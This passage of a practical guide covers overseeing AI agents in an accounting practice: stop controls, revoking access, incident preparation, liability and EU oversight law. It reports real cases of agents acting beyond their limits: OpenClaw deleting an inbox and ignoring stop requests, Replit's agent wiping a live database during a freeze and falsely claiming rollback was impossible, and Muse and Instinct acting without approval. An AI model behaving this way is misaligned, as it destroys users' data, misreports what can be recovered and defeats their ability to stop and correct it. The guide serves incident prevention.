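The same mismatch appears in medicine. In one study of 252 physicians using AI scribes, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but their impressions had no overall association with the measured change. Heavier use was associated with a modest reduction in note time, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for every additional 10 percentage points of use. One possible explanation is that people experience less effort as less time. The clinicians studied by Garcia and colleagues felt less burdened without working any faster.

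If the accountant timed her own work, she would leave out the time lost to errors she misses, because those come up later and sometimes somebody else has to deal with them. By the practice's own figures, she would measure a saving of 50.4 minutes a day with careful reading and 75.2 with skimming, when the true savings are 26.4 and 3.2. An accountant who goes by her own experience will therefore conclude that skimming is the better method.

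To measure the saving properly, the practice has a program randomly assign each suitable email to either the agent or an accountant working alone for two weeks. The program chooses only after the email arrives, and staff may not swap or skip any, which avoids the problem METR had with withheld tasks. Staff record the time from opening the email to sending the reply, excluding interruptions, and separately record time spent on instructions and tests. They estimate the catch rate from planted errors. For the next three months, anyone who finds a mistake in one of these replies notes which group it came from and the total time people spent correcting it.

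## Stopping an agent, undoing its work and settling who answers for it

Some mistakes can't wait for the next review, because the agent is still repeating them. Suppose that in a busy month the accounting practice lets its agent send reminders about missing papers without approval. A colleague has sorted the names in the list of papers without sorting the other columns, so each name is now next to another client's papers. The agent starts at 8:30 and sends a reminder every five minutes. At 10:00 a client calls to ask why her reminder mentions a loan she has never had. By then the agent has sent 18 reminders and has 42 to go.

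The accountant stops the run, revokes the agent's access, checks the logs to find out what it did, reverses what she can, tells the people affected, and changes the rule that allowed the mistake. She stops the run before looking for the cause because finding it could take all morning, and the agent would send another letter every five minutes.

### Stopping the run and revoking access

A stop control in the program that runs the agent is more reliable than a message telling the agent to stop, because the model may respond to the message with another tool call. Neither can cancel a command that another system has already accepted, such as a request to the mail server to delete 500 messages.

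Ending one run also leaves its trigger in place. If the accountant stops this morning's reminders but doesn't cancel the schedule, the agent will start again tomorrow. It may also be working in another app, since people can give a dot work in ChatGPT, in Slack or by text message. OpenAI now shows a dot's current work from all three in one place, along with what it is monitoring in the background, and users can delete tasks there. Without such a view, she could stop a task in one app and miss one that a colleague started in another.

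If the agent has divided the remaining 42 clients among three subagents, each subagent runs its own loop and may keep sending letters after the main run is stopped. The practice can test for this in advance by starting a harmless job with subagents, pressing stop and watching for further actions.

The accountant revokes the agent's access by removing the connection both at the mail provider and in the agent's app. An access token already issued may keep working until it expires, so she also disables the agent's separate account and watches the sent folder for the next hour. She exports the activity log before deleting anything, in case deleting the agent also deletes its records.

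An agent may keep reporting on an account after the user disconnects it. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, relays a report that Instinct, a personal assistant that people use through text messages, sent one tester a summary of her inbox hours after she disconnected her account. The assistant may have used messages it had already copied, or the connection may have stayed open. The mail provider's list of connected apps would help show which happened.

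### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to archive old email. The agent ran on a Mac mini and could execute commands on her mail accounts. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she then asked it to check a personal inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to".

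The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the model's context, so the program compacted the conversation, replacing older parts with a shorter version, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began moving messages to the trash in bulk, and one command targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep.

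Yue saw the commands in a chat on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and ended its processes. Readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which is a message containing only "stop". Each of her requests to stop contained other words, which may be why none worked.

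The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so the director could probably have restored many of them, but Tom's Hardware doesn't report whether she did.

Afterwards the agent saved her rule in a memory file that survives compaction, though removing its ability to delete mail would have protected the inbox better. Small trials, such as a test on 60 emails, can't reveal a fault that appears only when the context is full.

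### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent in July 2025. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but it could still change the live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment. When he questioned the agent, it confirmed that it had deleted the data despite the freeze. It also told him, wrongly, that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because every version of the database was gone. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work.

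The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already said that rollbacks covered database changes. A user who believes an agent's claim that data can't be recovered may therefore give up on data that still can be. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future.

Replit's rollback also discards everything done since the saved state, including edits that people made themselves. If the accounting practice restored Monday's client list on Wednesday, it would lose Tuesday's correct entries along with the agent's errors, so staff should copy the correct entries first.

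Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and began developing a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering or obeying a freeze.

### The Muse keyboard sale

Muse gave out Matt Robb's home address under an "allow always" permission while he was trying to sell a keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* follows the sale through his screenshots. The buyer agreed to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 p.m., reached Robb's building at about 9:15 and sent several messages while he waited. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

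Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before telling Robb, the only person who could have answered the door, what had happened, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. An agent that has made a mistake shouldn't apologise in its user's name without consent, because it may not know what went wrong and can commit the user to something new.

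Robb and Meta at first disagreed about permission. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, quotes a member of the Muse team saying that in similar cases Muse had followed direct instructions and asked correctly. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about this sale until the buyer was there. When they went through the records together, they traced the messages to his permanent permission, though he had still expected Muse to ask him before accepting an offer. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* describes the problem as a gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it.

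Meta found no breach of the privacy settings and, by Robb's account, promised to explain the permission more clearly. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Meta did admit a separate error, in which Muse had apparently suggested Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but that could not undo the disclosure of his address to strangers. He and the buyer made up, and the buyer later bought something else from him.

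### Preparing for an incident

Robb learned of the mistake from the agent, after the harm was done. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes how Shane Mac, a chief executive, learned from an employee that his Grok Bot had posted his bank balances in the company's Slack. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025. A security control detected only 11 of them, and the median incident took 70 days to come to light. The record includes only disclosed incidents, and Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, a business that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence in more than half of such cases.

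Four preparations decide how much staff can still do by then.

| Preparation | What it allows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log that the agent can't edit | Listing every message and change | It covers one channel but not the others, or staff delete it too early |
| Backups | Restoring deleted or altered files | The agent can delete them too, or nobody has practised restoring one |
| Delayed sending | Cancelling a letter before it leaves | Nobody reads the queue |
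| Limits on spending and on the number of actions | Capping the damage before anyone notices | The limit applies to each run, and the agent starts many runs |

Delayed sending prevents harm only if somebody in the office checks the queue. Suppose the mail server had held each of the practice's reminders for an hour. The client would have received hers an hour later and telephoned at 11 instead of 10, and about 18 letters would still have gone out by then. A colleague who read the first few letters before 9:30 could have stopped all 60. A limit of ten letters, after which the agent has to wait for a person, would have reduced the number sent from 18 to ten even if nobody had noticed the mistake.

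Since the practice had neither, the accountant is left with 18 letters that she can't take back. She takes the recipients from the mail server's records, not from the agent's account of its work, and compares each letter with an older copy of the list. Then she phones the clients who received a wrong letter and the clients whose papers it described. Under EU and UK data protection law, the practice must report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the practice must also tell the people concerned.

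The mis-sorted list caused the error, but it reached 18 people because the agent had permission to send reminders without approval. The practice withdraws that permission and has a program check that the client number in each reminder matches the papers it mentions. Before reconnecting the agent, the practice reruns that morning's list with sending disabled.

Someone also has to be responsible for overseeing the agent. Vogel, who heads EqualAI, an AI governance organisation, describes an exercise in which executives handled a simulated crisis at a mock company. The company's audit trails lacked the detail needed to reconstruct what an agent had done, and everyone had assumed that someone was responsible for oversight, but nobody had been assigned the job. The practice therefore names one accountant and a deputy who may stop the agent without asking anyone, and keeps the instructions on paper.

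### When an agent's acts bind its user

In most of the United States, an order that an agent places can bind its user even if the user never saw it. The main rules come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as an automated means of starting an action or responding to one without a person's review. Section 14, which Minnesota enacted as Minnesota Statutes' *325L.14 AUTOMATED TRANSACTIONS*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed to.

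Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents that find and buy things can probably commit their users to contracts under these rules. It is still unclear how courts will treat a program that chooses its own steps, since the law was written when most such programs followed fixed rules. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so it doesn't make every agreement valid.

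Users may find it hard to escape a contract on the grounds that their agent exceeded its instructions. When a human employee does this, the employer can sometimes argue that the employee had no authority and that the other side had no reason to think otherwise. That argument is harder to use for a program, because American legal scholars generally treat it as its user's tool rather than as an agent in that legal sense. The 1999 act lets people withdraw from some errors, but only their own errors in dealing with somebody else's automated system, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. The act doesn't help a customer whose own agent orders 11, though that customer might still succeed under general contract law, for example by showing that the seller must have recognised the mistake.

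A business can also be liable for what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booking a flight after his grandmother's death relied on incorrect information from the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded him $650.88 in damages, essentially the difference between the fares, according to Mondaq.

According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care and had negligently given him inaccurate information through its chatbot, and that he relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Small-claims decisions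 like this don't bind other courts, and the case concerned a company's chatbot, not a personal assistant. But a client who paid a penalty because the practice's agent gave her the wrong deadline could make the same claim as the customer, and accountants owe their clients a duty of care in any case.

Since January 2026, California has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss. Vogel also mentions a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

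### Recovering the loss

A user who has to compensate somebody will usually struggle to recover the money from the agent's maker. Meta warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions". OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024 provided the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was more. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, that is $240, less than many late-filing penalties. Some countries' consumer laws restrict such limits, and larger customers can negotiate. But in EqualAI's exercise, the mock company's contracts didn't address who would be responsible for an agent's mistake. The practice should settle who is responsible before it connects client data, and check whether its professional insurance covers letters written by software.

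US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but this limit may not cover an agent's unwanted purchases. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Somebody who stores a card for an agent has given it some authority, so a bank may treat an unwanted purchase as a dispute with the shop rather than as fraud. These rules refer to persons, and how they apply to software is unsettled. A record showing that the user approved a different item, or nothing at all, would strengthen the user's case.

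How an agent pays can matter as much as the law. Annica Benning, a communications professional, told *The Wall Street Journal*, in a report carried by Mint, that Instinct bought her a bikini she had never approved. She couldn't cancel the order, and because the agent had used store credit, there was no card payment to dispute. Instinct also booked her a restaurant table on an evening when she had other plans, but the restaurant agreed to waive its $50-a-head fee when she asked. Another Instinct user, the investor Jason Yeh, had asked only for a list of available tables but was left with a $200 cancellation fee, Vogel reports.

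### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal description of human oversight, but it applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. After a postponement in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They would not normally apply to an agent that drafts client letters and tracks filing deadlines, but probably would if the same agent ranked job applicants.

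The makers of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
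- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Meeting the last requirement takes more than ending a process. If an agent stops halfway through renaming client folders, staff may be unable to find papers under either the old or the new names. A safe state might mean that the agent finishes the current folder, records where it stopped and starts nothing else. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months.

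Data protection law applies more widely, because it depends on the decision rather than on a list of high-risk systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job applicant could have such an effect, but choosing whom to remind about missing papers normally wouldn't. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the exception is for a contract or consent, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than the EU does, but keeps similar safeguards.

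A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person is involved at the end. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide about a contract. In 2018, European data protection authorities adopted guidelines that require human oversight to be meaningful rather than a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

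Suppose the practice's agent ranks 200 job applicants and an accountant has ten minutes to approve the list of rejections. She has three seconds for each person, which isn't enough to read an application, so her approval would be very unlikely to count as meaningful oversight. For that, she would need to see the applications as well as the ranking, have enough time and knowledge to judge them, and be able to change the result without having to justify every departure from the agent's advice. The practice could also record how often she changes a decision and test her with planted errors.

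If the agent sends the rejections by itself and the accountant reviews them a week later, she is supervising results, but the decisions were still solely automated when they reached the applicants. Where an exception applies, her later review may serve as the human intervention that the law requires. The review doesn't create an exception, so for decisions of this kind the practice has to have her judge each application before the rejection goes out.
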